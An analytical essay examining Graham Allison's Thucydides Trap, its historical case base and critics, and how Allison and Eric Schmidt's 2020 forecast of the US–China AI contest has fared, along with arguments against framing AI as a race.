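# Graham Allison's Thucydides Trap and the US–China AI race

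## What the Thucydides Trap says and how well history supports it

The Thucydides Trap is the political scientist Graham Allison's name for the heightened risk of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling power. Allison has in mind China as the rising power and the United States as the ruling one. The name comes from Thucydides, the Athenian general who wrote a history of the Peloponnesian War (431 to 404 BC) between Athens and Sparta. Thucydides wrote, in the translation Allison prefers, that "the rise of Athens and the fear that this instilled in Sparta" made the war "inevitable". Allison has since applied the idea to artificial intelligence with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

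The novelist Herman Wouk used the phrase first, in a lecture at the U.S. Naval War College in April 1980. He compared the Cold War to the falling-out between Athens and Sparta after their joint victory over Persia, and asked how the world might break out of "this Thucydidean trap". Allison revived the term around 2011 and made it the subject of his 2017 book, *Destined for War: Can America and China Escape Thucydides's Trap?* The term caught on quickly among officials and journalists, and China's leader Xi Jinping has used it too.

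### How the trap is supposed to work

In *The U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, a summary from about three years after the book, Allison names three drivers: material reality, psychology and politics. Materially, one state's economy and armed forces grow much faster than the other's, and it starts to press on positions that the leading state regards as its own. Psychologically, the ruling power grows fearful, while people in the rising power come to feel entitled to more room and deference than they get, an attitude Allison, following the Greeks, calls arrogance. Each side reads the other's moves as attempts to displace it or hold it down. Domestic politics makes this worse because no politician wants a rival to look tougher on national security, so leaders who might prefer to concede something risk political damage if they do.

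None of this starts a war by itself, but it leaves both governments less able to handle a crisis. An event they could otherwise have managed, often the act of an ally or another third party, forces one of them to react, the other reacts in turn, and both end up in a war neither wanted.

Allison's usual example is the outbreak of war in 1914. Between 1860 and 1913, Germany's share of world manufacturing rose from 4.8 to 14.8 percent while Britain's fell from 19.9 to 13.6 percent, according to *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, a set of historical summaries by Allison's team at Harvard's Belfer Center. Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted Germany to be a "World Power", and in the 1890s Admiral Tirpitz set out to build a navy to support that ambition. The Germans meant the fleet to earn British respect, but by 1902 the minister in charge of the Royal Navy was convinced that it was for a war with Britain. Britain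 built more warships than Germany and moved closer to France and Russia, while Germany tied itself to Austria-Hungary, a weak ally that it could not do without. Then in June 1914 a Serb assassin killed the Austrian archduke in Sarajevo, which set off the chain of events that Allison describes in the Carnegie Council's *Can America and China Escape Thucydides Trap*.

As the Harvard team acknowledges, Germany also feared Russia, which was catching up fast. Observers expected the Russian army to outnumber Germany's three to one by 1917, and new railways, largely funded by France, would let Russia mobilize in two weeks, when German war planners had assumed six. Many in Berlin favored preventive war, which meant attacking now because they expected Germany to be weaker later. Fear of Russia and of losing Austria-Hungary was the main reason Germany gave its ally a free hand after Sarajevo. The best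 example of the trap therefore involves two rivalries, and in the one that did most to start the fighting, Germany was the power that feared a rising rival.

Hugh White, an Australian strategist, largely agrees with Allison but argues in Jackson's *Book Review Roundtable* that wars don't happen by accident, because somebody always chooses to fight. In July 1914 each government expected the others to back down, and by the time they learned otherwise, retreat looked worse than war. White sees the same overconfidence in Washington and Beijing.

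The idea of a war nobody wanted fits 1914 better than it fits other cases. According to Harvard's own summaries, Bismarck provoked the war of 1870 because he thought he needed it to unite Germany, Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden argued for striking the Hapsburgs first, and Hitler set out to conquer. Each case involved a rivalry between a rising and a ruling power, but the powers did not stumble into war.

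Allison insists that war is not inevitable ("No. To repeat: no") and says the book's purpose is to prevent the future it describes. But he told Tiezzi (2017), in *Graham Allison*, that if leaders in both capitals carried on as they had for twenty years, the odds of stumbling into war seemed to him "greater than even".

### The sixteen cases

Allison's evidence for a general pattern is a list of sixteen rivalries since 1500, of which his team counts twelve as ending in war. To compile it, the team went through broad histories by writers such as A. J. P. Taylor and Paul Kennedy, along with surveys by political scientists, and noted every contest these works identified between a major rising power and a major ruling one. The team checked each case against specialist accounts and, where historians differed significantly, followed *The New Cambridge Modern History*. The Belfer Center's *Resources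 and Methodology* defines the supposed cause of war as a rapid shift in the balance of power toward a rival that could displace the leader, either in a region or in a domain such as sea power. It defines war as a military conflict that kills at least 1,000 people a year.

| Period | Ruling power | Rising power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 15th century | Portugal | Spain | No war |
| Early 16th century | France | Hapsburgs | Hapsburg–Valois Wars |
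| 16th–17th centuries | Hapsburgs | Ottoman Empire | Ottoman–Hapsburg wars |
| Early 17th century | Hapsburgs | Sweden | Thirty Years' War |
| Mid-to-late 17th century | Dutch Republic | England | Anglo-Dutch Wars |
| Late 17th to mid-18th century | France | Great Britain | Four wars, 1689–1763 |
| Late 18th to early 19th century | Great Britain | France | Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars |
| Mid-19th century | France and Britain | Russia | Crimean War |
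| Mid-19th century | France | Germany | Franco-Prussian War |
| Late 19th to early 20th century | China and Russia | Japan | Sino-Japanese and Russo-Japanese Wars |
| Early 20th century | Britain | United States | No war |
| Early 20th century | Britain, with France and Russia | Germany | First World War |
| Mid-20th century | Soviet Union, France and Britain | Germany | Second World War |
| Mid-20th century | United States | Japan | Second World War |
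| 1940s–1980s | United States | Soviet Union | No war |
| 1990s onward | Britain and France | Germany | No war |

The four peaceful rivalries avoided war for different reasons. Portugal and Spain came close to fighting over Columbus's discoveries, but neither could easily afford another war, and both crowns feared excommunication by the pope. In 1494 they renegotiated his proposed dividing line in the Treaty of Tordesillas. Britain let the United States have its way in the Western Hemisphere, making concessions over Canada, fishing rights and the future Panama Canal. In 1904 its First Sea Lord called preparing for war with America "an utter waste of time". Most historians think nuclear weapons prevented a direct Soviet–American war, though some point to distance, or to spy planes and satellites that made dangerous misunderstandings less likely. After reunification, Germany sought influence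 through European economic integration and chose not to build armed forces to match its wealth.

Allison takes the distinction between vital and merely vested interests from the British case, and five Cs from the Cold War: caution, communication, constraints, compromise and cooperation. These meant avoiding surprises in the other side's sphere of influence, installing a hotline, keeping uniformed forces from shooting at each other, tolerating Soviet rule over Eastern Europe, and working together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He also wants both governments to stop third parties from dragging them into a conflict. North Korea and Taiwan are the obvious dangers.

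This advice is sensible, but it is hard to tell how well the precedents apply today. Nobody now has the authority the pope had in 1494. Britain yielded partly because it had worse enemies closer to home, and Germany rose under an American security guarantee that also covered its neighbors. The Cold War is the only precedent that looks much like the present.

### What twelve out of sixteen is worth

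Twelve wars in sixteen cases is a rate of 75 percent. Even if the cases were independent draws from one stable process, which is a generous assumption, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from roughly 51 to 90 percent (using Wilson's method, which suits small samples).

Allison's sixteen cases are not independent. Britain is a principal in eight of them and France in seven. The Second World War appears twice. The Hapsburgs' wars with France and with the Ottomans were partly one struggle, since Francis I of France allied with Sultan Suleiman against Charles V. Sixteen overlapping cases provide less information than sixteen independent ones, so the uncertainty interval should be wider, though nobody can calculate with much confidence how much wider.

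Twelve of the fourteen rivalries before 1945 ended in war (86 percent), and neither of the two since then has. Two cases are weak evidence of a change. The same method gives an interval for the war rate since 1945 that reaches 66 percent, and if the sixteen outcomes were shuffled at random, both of the later cases would be peaceful one time in twenty. But anyone who thinks the rules changed in 1945, most obviously because of nuclear weapons, cannot rely on the earlier fourteen cases and has only two left.

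The 75 percent figure is a rate per rivalry, and several of these rivalries lasted for decades (the one between the Hapsburgs and the Ottomans for well over a century), so it doesn't give the odds of war in any particular decade. The Crimean War also counts the same as the Second World War. *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?* cautions that the probability of a particular event depends on everything else known about it, not just on the frequency across a class of events.

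### Disputes over the cases

Critics have objected most to the choice of cases. Rosemary Foot of Oxford, writing in Jackson's roundtable, asks why Japan's economic challenge to the United States from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s is missing. In 1990 some 68 percent of Americans thought Japan's economic threat was greater than the Soviet military threat, but the United States and Japan later revised their defense guidelines together. Foot notes that the Soviet Union is also missing as a major power whose economy China, Germany and Japan all overtook. She also cites the political scientist Steve Chan, who argues that the United States had the world's largest economy by the 1870s, so if it is counted as a contender from then on, Germany's overtaking of Britain was never the central contest.

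Other critics object to how Allison's team read the cases they did include. In the same roundtable, the classicist Neville Morley doubts that Britain and France formed a single ruling power facing Germany in the 1990s, or that Anglo-German rivalry explains the outbreak of war in 1914. His deeper complaint is that Allison argues in a circle, describing past events in the theory's terms and then offering those descriptions as proof of the theory. The historian Arthur Waldron, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *There is no Thucydides Trap* (2017), objects that Japan, the rising power, launched the surprise attack on Russia in 1904. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, refers in a review for NDU Press (2017) to the book's "quasi-theoretical foundation" and thinks we can learn little from cases in eras with different ideas about war and power.

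If the critics are right, a smaller share of cases count as wars of the trap. No longer counting 1904 and 1914 as such wars reduces the record to ten of sixteen, or 62.5 percent, with an interval of roughly 39 to 82 percent, which no longer excludes a rate of 50 percent or lower. Keeping those two but adding Foot's two peaceful omissions gives twelve of eighteen, or 67 percent, and making both changes gives ten of eighteen, or 56 percent. Removing Germany in the 1990s from the original list would instead raise the figure to twelve of fifteen, or 80 percent. Allison could also fairly answer that 1914 still counts if the pair is changed to Germany and Russia, because German fear of Russia is the sort of fear Thucydides had in mind.

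Allison's team answers the charge of selection bias by saying that it sought every case, not a sample, so the usual problem does not arise. That works only if the list is complete. The team is still looking for more cases, and general histories probably cover wars more fully than peaceful overtakings, so a list drawn from them is likely to include too few peaceful rivalries. There are also no agreed metrics for power, as the team concedes, so deciding which state was rising and which was ruling takes considerable judgment.

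Allison answers "Agreed" to the complaint that sixteen cases are too few, in an appendix that Hanania quotes in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*. He says he wanted to explore a phenomenon, not "create a data set for statisticians". Yet Hanania also quotes him writing in 2015 that, "judging by the historical record, war is more likely than not." These positions conflict, because if the list is only a source of analogies, it can suggest what to watch for but can't show how likely war is.

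### Did Thucydides mean "inevitable"?

According to Morley, the Greek word translated as "inevitable" is closer to "compelled" or "forced", and Thucydides' narrative repeatedly shows structural pressure, personalities, decisions and chance combining, so that things might have gone otherwise. *Thucydides' Other "Traps"* (Misenheimer, 2019) likewise finds no support in the text for a rule about rising and ruling powers. Allison's side replies, on the web page *Counterarguments*, that Thucydides was exaggerating for emphasis and that the trap implies neither fatalism nor pessimism. Morley grants that the looser reading suits Allison better. Since Allison already rejects inevitability, the translation matters little to his argument.

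Whether Thucydides was right about the war's cause matters more. Waldron cites the classicists Donald Kagan and Ernst Badian against the whole idea. The political scientist Joseph Nye, drawing on Kagan, argued that Athenian power had stopped growing by the time war came, and that Sparta fought because Athenian blunders made the risk seem worth taking. In *Unravelling the Thucydides' Trap*, Platias and Trigkas attribute the war to calculated choice rather than the inadvertent escalation Allison describes. Foot points out that Thucydides offers no direct evidence of what the Spartans feared. Morley seems right that Kagan's dissent does not disprove the trap but does mean that Thucydides' authority can't settle the matter. The Peloponnesian War is not among Allison's sixteen cases, so without it he would lose the trap's name and an illustration, but his count would not change.

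### Rival theories

In 1958, decades before Allison, the political scientist A. F. K. Organski linked shifts in power with war in what became power transition theory. In this theory, a dominant state builds an international order that suits itself and its friends. A challenger dissatisfied with that order goes to war to change it once the two states are roughly equal, which later researchers defined as the challenger having 80 percent of the dominant state's power. Satisfied challengers do not fight, so the theory handles the Anglo-American case better than Allison does. The United States was plausibly content with the British-led order and only wanted a bigger share of it, so Organski's followers would expect peace, while Allison has to explain it as an exception.

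Jack Levy of Rutgers describes problems with the theory itself in DiCicco, Chong and colleagues' *Roundtable XII-2* (2020). Organski thought the challenger attacks before it overtakes the leader. When he and Jacek Kugler tested the idea more thoroughly, they concluded that it attacks afterward, but later work in the same school moved back toward Organski's original view. Attacking early is puzzling, since the challenger would probably lose and could wait instead. The declining state has more reason to attack early, but Mira Rapp-Hooper, in Jackson's roundtable, finds it hard to name a war that such a state began for purely preventive reasons. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to measure dissatisfaction, though they have tried the similarity of states' alliances and the cost of borrowing money, among other things. For China, the main question is whether it is dissatisfied, and Chan argues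 that Beijing has mostly not been trying to overturn the existing order.

Levy finds it surprising that Allison's project does not acknowledge this earlier research. Allison adds an emphasis on fear. His team treats perceptions of power as part of the cause of war, whereas Organski's followers have mostly compared GDP. He also allows either side to start the war, which makes his account easier to fit to the historical record than Organski's and harder to prove wrong.

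Michael Beckley's challenge is more awkward for Allison because it reverses the timing. In *Foreign Policy* in 2021, Beckley and Hal Brands argued that a country whose position keeps improving should put off a showdown until it is stronger. In their view, the danger comes when a long rise stalls, through slower growth, a hostile coalition or both, and the country's leaders decide to take what they can before their chance passes. They read the Russo-Japanese War, the First World War and the Pacific War this way, and believe China is now near its peak.

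Some of the evidence in Harvard's case file supports them. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor after the American oil embargo cut off its fuel. Its leaders believed that "if the sun is not ascending, it is descending". Germany in 1914 expected the Russian army to grow beyond what it could match. Japan's 1904 war with Russia fits less obviously, since Japan's armed forces had grown enormously over the previous ten years.

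Allison responds to talk of a Chinese slowdown by saying that forecasters had predicted one every year for nineteen years, and that American planners would be wrong to base their strategy on China's failure. This doesn't address Brands and Beckley's claim about what China would do if it did slow. Allison would worry while China is gaining fastest, whereas Brands and Beckley would worry once it stops gaining.

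## What Allison and Schmidt say about China and AI

Allison and Schmidt set out their view of the AI contest in *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, an essay they intended as a warning, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in August 2020. Schmidt was then chairing the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to work out how America could keep its lead. Much of the text had already appeared in The National Interest as *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, where Allison described his collaborator only as a prominent leader in the technology industry. The wording of that version dates it to 2019, so most of the evidence in the 2020 essay is from 2019 or earlier.

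### The argument of the 2020 essay

Allison and Schmidt called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in AI, meaning it already matched the United States in both commercial and military uses. Many American security officials thought China could never be more than a "near-peer competitor". Allison and Schmidt expected China to move ahead within a decade unless Americans mobilized.

Allison and Schmidt also thought the Chinese Communist Party had a stronger motive than economic growth for pursuing AI. Governing 1.4 billion people from the center is very hard, and Americans had assumed since the Soviet collapse that authoritarian governments would eventually fail. AI might let the Party monitor and manage the population well enough to survive, and then present its system to other countries as better than democracy. They compared Xi's task of keeping ninety million Party members with Jeff Bezos's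 task of keeping over a hundred million Amazon Prime subscribers, which Amazon does partly by using AI to learn what they want. They thought AI would help companies and armed forces in both countries but strengthen the system of government only in China.

Allison and Schmidt compared the two countries on six groups of indicators: products, financial markets, research papers and patents, international competitions, talent, and the "national operating environment" of laws, public attitudes and government support. China led on most of their figures. Chinese consumers spent $50 through mobile payments for every dollar Americans spent that way, Chinese teams took the top five places in a 2018 face-recognition contest, and Chinese universities produced 185,000 computer scientists a year, compared with 65,000 in the United States. But Allison and Schmidt expected America to keep its lead in advanced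 semiconductors, enterprise software and quantum computing for another decade.

Allison and Schmidt argued that China would have the advantage if the decade was mostly about applying known methods, which they called implementation, because success would depend on having the most good data and the most people to clean it. If the important advances were instead breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning (the many-layered neural networks behind modern AI), the United States would have the advantage. Half the world's top AI researchers worked for American companies, which could recruit from everywhere, while China drew almost entirely on its own population.

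### Five questions and a strategy

Allison and Schmidt described the United States and China as being in a "Thucydidean rivalry" and asked what an AI arms race between them would risk. They expected AI to drive future wars because software can observe, decide and act much faster than a human pilot. They also thought the leading country would be the first to learn which existing weapons AI had made obsolete, as Germany understood submarines before Britain did.

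Five unanswered questions worried Allison and Schmidt. The first was whether machines far smarter than people could bring about the disasters of science fiction. Both men were skeptical, but less confident than they had once been. The second was whether AI left to itself could develop small deviations that build up into a catastrophe, as Henry Kissinger feared. The third was whether the United States should explore developing military AI jointly with China, much as Secretary of War Henry Stimson considered sharing the atomic bomb with the Soviet Union in 1945. The fourth was whether an AI race would level off in something like mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power can attack the other without being destroyed in return. The fifth was whether the two countries had shared interests they had not yet recognized, like the US–Soviet interests that produced the hotline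 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The question about MAD matters most for the trap. Allison and Schmidt thought the nuclear stalemate helped keep the peace for seven decades, but in 2020 they could not identify a similar plateau in AI. They did not explain why, but a plausible reason is that a country that can already destroy its rival gains little from a better bomb, whereas nobody knows of a level of AI capability beyond which a further lead stops being useful. Such a level may still exist, and in 2025 Schmidt co-wrote a proposal for a form of AI deterrence.

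Allison and Schmidt argued that the United States should try to be the smartest competitor, since it could not be the biggest. It should recruit the best people from around the world and build on the reach of English and of American platforms such as Android and Facebook. It should also cooperate with China against threats that neither country could protect itself from alone, such as climate change, financial crises, and provocations over North Korea or Taiwan. They suspected that limits on AI might be another area for cooperation, but they didn't say what those limits would be.

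### How the forecast has fared

Allison and Schmidt's "best judgment" was that, if the trajectory at the time continued, the United States would keep a narrow lead in AI for five years, until August 2025, and China would then catch up and quickly pass it.

In December 2026 the best publicly available models were still American. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. For each model, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight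 model, was 177 days behind, so China leads among open-weight models.

The gap in hacking ability is wider. The AI research group Epoch AI published Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* in October 2026. The best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute had found a somewhat smaller gap. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two slightly older Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

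China has clearly gained ground over the longer run. According to the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the gap between the two countries' frontier models (the most capable at a given time) has shrunk from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three, even as Washington tightened its controls on chip exports. But recent figures do not suggest that China is starting to overtake the US rapidly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because closed models keep gaining the ability to do new and more valuable tasks.

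These numbers have several gaps, which don't all favor the same side. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Public benchmarks may also overstate how well open models perform, because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions.

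On the other hand, measuring from the release of the weights overstates Kimi's lag. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot was already selling access on October 23, and counting from that date would cut the lag at release from 64 days to 52. For a short time, only one American company had a model on the market that scored higher than Kimi on another Artificial Analysis index. Kimi scored 55, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53.

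A lag in months also doesn't measure how much AI a country can run. That depends on compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. Two countries with equally good models would still be unequal if one could run seven times as many copies. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

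The first half of the forecast has therefore held up fairly well, but the second half has not come true in the sixteen months since it was due. Allison and Schmidt could reply that "quickly" does not specify a date and that they also spoke more loosely of the decade ahead, which runs to 2030. They could add that the forecast assumed Washington would not change course, which it did by restricting chip exports. Their failure to define what passing the United States would mean is harder to defend. The essay opens by warning that China could overtake America in *applying* AI, and if that is what passing means, comparing the two countries' best models does not test the forecast.

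### Which indicators misled

The essay came out more than two years before ChatGPT and does not discuss large language models. Many of its indicators measured success at narrower uses of AI, which turned out to be a poor predictor of who would build the best general-purpose systems.

Mobile payments are the clearest case. Americans already had credit cards, so the $50-to-$1 ratio mostly reflected how people in each country were used to paying. Allison and Schmidt cared about payments because they generate data, which can help a lender judge who will repay a loan. But language models learned mainly from text and code, much of it from an internet that companies in both countries could copy. China did lead in face recognition, but the essay itself says the United States had conceded that field because of privacy concerns, so China's lead was little evidence of what American companies could do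 in other fields.

The essay also emphasized five companies that Xi had designated as national champions: Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime. The Chinese models in the comparisons above come from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, none of which was on the list.

Some of the figures were weaker than they looked even in 2020. China had 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and the United States had 116, but the headline of the cited article also says that America kept its advantage in performance. The claim that Chinese startups received half of the venture capital invested in AI "in 2018" is based on a February 2018 article about 2017.

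The claim that brain power matters more than computing power in AI was more consequential. Moonshot's trouble serving its customers suggests that compute is a serious constraint for Chinese companies. Still, the claim looks more overstated than backwards. If compute were all that mattered, China, with a seventh of America's share of it, would probably be more than a few months behind. Allison and Schmidt seem to have given each factor the wrong weight. They correctly expected the United States to stay ahead in advanced chips for a decade, but they barely adjusted their forecast for this and based it largely on data and numbers of graduates.

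Allison and Schmidt's conditional argument has held up better than their forecast. Large language models were the kind of breakthrough they thought would favor the United States, and American companies did take the lead. Their forecast was wrong because they expected implementation to matter more than new breakthroughs.

### What they have said since

*The Great Tech Rivalry* (Allison, Klyman and colleagues, December 2021), this time with Schmidt as a reviewer, extended the comparison to 5G, quantum technology, semiconductors, biotechnology and green energy. It repeated Schmidt's phrase about a full-spectrum peer, although some of the evidence had shifted in America's favor. Five of the ten most valuable AI startups had been American and five Chinese in 2020, but seven were now American. The number of Chinese firms among the twenty most valuable internet companies had fallen from nine to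 seven. The AI chapter omitted the earlier line about brain power and listed hardware alongside algorithms as an area where breakthroughs would favor the United States. Allison and his colleagues still concluded that China would have the advantage in a decade of implementation.

By 2023 Allison was putting more emphasis on the shared danger. Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, called the United States the leading AI superpower and China the only other one, on the ground that no other country had the talent, the institutions and the "mass computing capacity" to train the most advanced models. They thought the Cold War offered the best guidance available, but named three ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons:

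- Private companies are driving AI, whereas governments built the bomb. Companies competing with one another will give too little weight to the national interest.
- AI is digital. Inspectors can count missiles, and arms control worked where each side could check on the other, but AI work in a laboratory is hard to observe.
- AI moves too fast for negotiations that last decades. Limits have to come before countries build AI into their security systems.

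The missing plateau may also be partly explained by how hard it is to check what the other side has, since MAD required each side to know roughly what the other could do. Kissinger and Allison rejected proposals to pause or abolish AI, arguing that no great power has ever given up a technology it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. They wanted Presidents Biden and Xi to discuss the risks in person, with a joint group of scientists to advise them. They also wanted an international agency to follow eventually, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. At the time, they saw a "narrow window" in which only two countries had to agree.

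Schmidt's view of which country leads has changed more than once. In October 2023 he said that the United States was ahead. In November 2024, at a Harvard forum moderated by Allison, he said it was falling behind, according to The Harvard Crimson. He said that cutting off China's supply of advanced chips had "worked for a while", but that Chinese companies had gathered enough of them anyway. Raschka's figures do not show that China had taken the lead by then, at least among models with public weights. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that startled the American industry in January 2025, was 130 days behind when it came out.

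Schmidt also told the forum that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses human abilities) would gain a profound advantage, and that a lead of even a few months could grow. If he is right, today's three-month gap matters a great deal; otherwise, it may mean only that Chinese users wait three months longer for a given capability.

Schmidt took a third position in December 2025. In *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, Schmidt (2025) wrote that American companies led at the frontier while China was concentrating on using AI throughout its economy. He cited a poll in which 60 percent of Chinese employees used AI at least weekly, compared with 37 percent of American workers. He thought the greatest risk was that America would win at the frontier and still lose the "AI era". He was returning to the essay's argument about implementation, with adoption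 by workers and factories in place of mobile payments. The poll doesn't show how much people gain from using AI, so it is weak evidence that China is ahead even in putting AI to use.

Allison has said less about who is winning. At Davos in January 2026, he warned that the international security order was at greater risk than at any time in his audience's lives. However, *Graham Allison Sees 'Mutual Deterrence' Stabilizing China-U.S. Relations* (Xu, 2026) presents him as believing that deterrence steadies relations between the two countries. In Dalian that June, he said both governments recognize that some applications of AI may be bad for both of them, according to *'Looming dangers' under China-US ties* (Cao, 2026).

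### Winning the race and avoiding the trap

The 2020 essay calls AI a race that the United States "can and must win". In Allison's Thucydides Trap, the ruling power's fear of being overtaken makes war more likely, and an essay written to alarm Americans about China adds to that fear. Chinese officials who read that America must win also have some reason to conclude that the United States means to hold their country down. A narrow American victory wouldn't obviously reduce the risk of war, because the United States would still feel threatened.

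Allison and Schmidt argue that rivals can compete ruthlessly and cooperate closely at the same time. Their example is Apple and Samsung, which compete in the smartphone market even though Samsung is Apple's largest component supplier. The example shows that this is possible, but companies can enforce their contracts in court, and neither Apple nor Samsung has to worry that the other will attack it. The Cold War is a better precedent because Washington and Moscow agreed to limit some of their weapons during a decades-long arms race.

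The Cold War bargain, however, depended on both sides knowing that they would not survive a war. Allison and Schmidt appeal to the same logic at the end of their essay, saying that the two countries can find ways to coexist if their only alternative is mutual destruction. That reasonably describes the choice on nuclear war and climate change, but applying it to AI assumes a shared danger that both governments take as seriously as they took the bomb. A few pages earlier, Allison and Schmidt had said they could find no AI equivalent of MAD. Allison's remark in Dalian suggests he thinks the two governments have begun to see such a danger, but recognizing that some uses of AI could hurt both countries is still much weaker than knowing that neither could survive a fight.

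## The case against calling it a race

Allison and Schmidt called AI a race that America must win, and many American politicians talk the same way. In this framing, AI development is a contest between the United States and China with a finish line and one winner. Critics accept that the two countries compete, but they argue that Americans have misunderstood what the competition is about and that acting on this mistake could do harm.

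### Different goals

Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026) that the competition is splitting into several domains, including the most advanced models, the chips and data centers behind them, influence over which technology other countries use, and AI built into robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one doesn't automatically carry over to the others. Kahl expects an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies keep the best models while Chinese companies spread cheaper ones around the world and put AI into machines. Kahl and Mitre's earlier *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* counted at least five separate races, so Kahl objects more to the idea of a single race than to the word "race".

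Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology, called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" in a June 2026 Brookings discussion, *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* He meant that Chinese leaders take AI very seriously but mainly want to use it in manufacturing, health care, education and government, whereas American companies are fixated on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first.

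Chinese policy documents mostly support Chan. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing also has not moved to pool the country's compute, which a serious state-led AGI program would probably require.

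Spending also differs. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. This gap is weaker evidence about goals than it looks because, as Chan acknowledges, export controls and a shortage of capital hold Chinese companies back. A company that can't buy the best chips will spend less on them whatever its goals. Some Chinese experts also say that large language models are not the best route to advanced AI, an argument that an article from the Council on Foreign Relations calls "self-serving".

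People who think the race is real can quote Chinese sources, whose statements are good evidence that Beijing wants to lead in AI but don't show that it is racing toward AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a Bloomberg headline saying that Alibaba's chief executive called AGI the company's primary objective. DeepSeek has similar ambitions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Xi telling the Politburo in 2018 that China must occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and the computer scientist Gao Wen has described AI in *People's Daily* as a commanding height in the competition between major powers. But when Xi returned to the subject in April 2025, he wanted AI to be "strongly oriented toward applications".

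The critics therefore seem right about official priorities, though this may matter less than they think. Companies in both countries are building general-purpose models that write code and carry out long tasks. If that work leads to AGI, Chinese companies a few months behind the Americans could get there without the Chinese government ever making it a national goal.

### No finish line

The space race ended when Americans landed on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no such endpoint. US officials have not agreed on what winning would mean. According to Transformer, Biden's officials worried about who would reach AGI first and restricted China's access to chips. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, which gives the US a reason to sell chips to China.

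Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, also think that when a leader speeds up, its rivals tend to speed up too. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept quiet about how it worked. But the release showed that the approach could succeed, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Companies also learn from a rival's model by training their own on its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic documented three Chinese companies using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges for this purpose. Some technological leads last for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but these depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. Much of what AI developers know gets out through published papers, departing employees and the products themselves.

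Being first may also matter less than using AI widely. At Brookings, R. David Edelman, a former cyber official in the Obama White House, said that a model could score 100 on every benchmark and still do little for the country that built it if companies could not use it or would not pay for it.

The best reply is that a small lead could compound. In the "dominance doctrine" that Amadori and colleagues describe, human experts no longer limit the pace of progress once AI systems can do most AI research. The country with the best systems then improves them fastest, and its lead grows until it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could dominate every rival. The early stages may already be visible, since AI coding agents now do a crucial part of AI engineering (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Even Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh,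 a Cambridge researcher and a leading critic of the race framing, thinks the leader could plausibly make its advantage permanent at some point.

Simple arithmetic shows why a lead of a few months might matter. Suppose the amount of useful work that AI can do doubles every year. A country three months ahead then has a 19 percent advantage over its rival. If automated research shortens the doubling time to one month, the same three-month lead gives it eight times its rival's capability.

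Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress would keep accelerating like this. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. China is well placed on electricity, since according to Chan it has added as much generating capacity in four years as there is in the entire American grid. They also say that competitors would soon catch up once their own systems began improving themselves. But a rival that started three months later on the same path would stay three months behind until the leader slowed down. The argument from copying is also weakest here, because a company could keep its best system to itself during the crucial months, which would stop rivals from distilling it, though not from spying.

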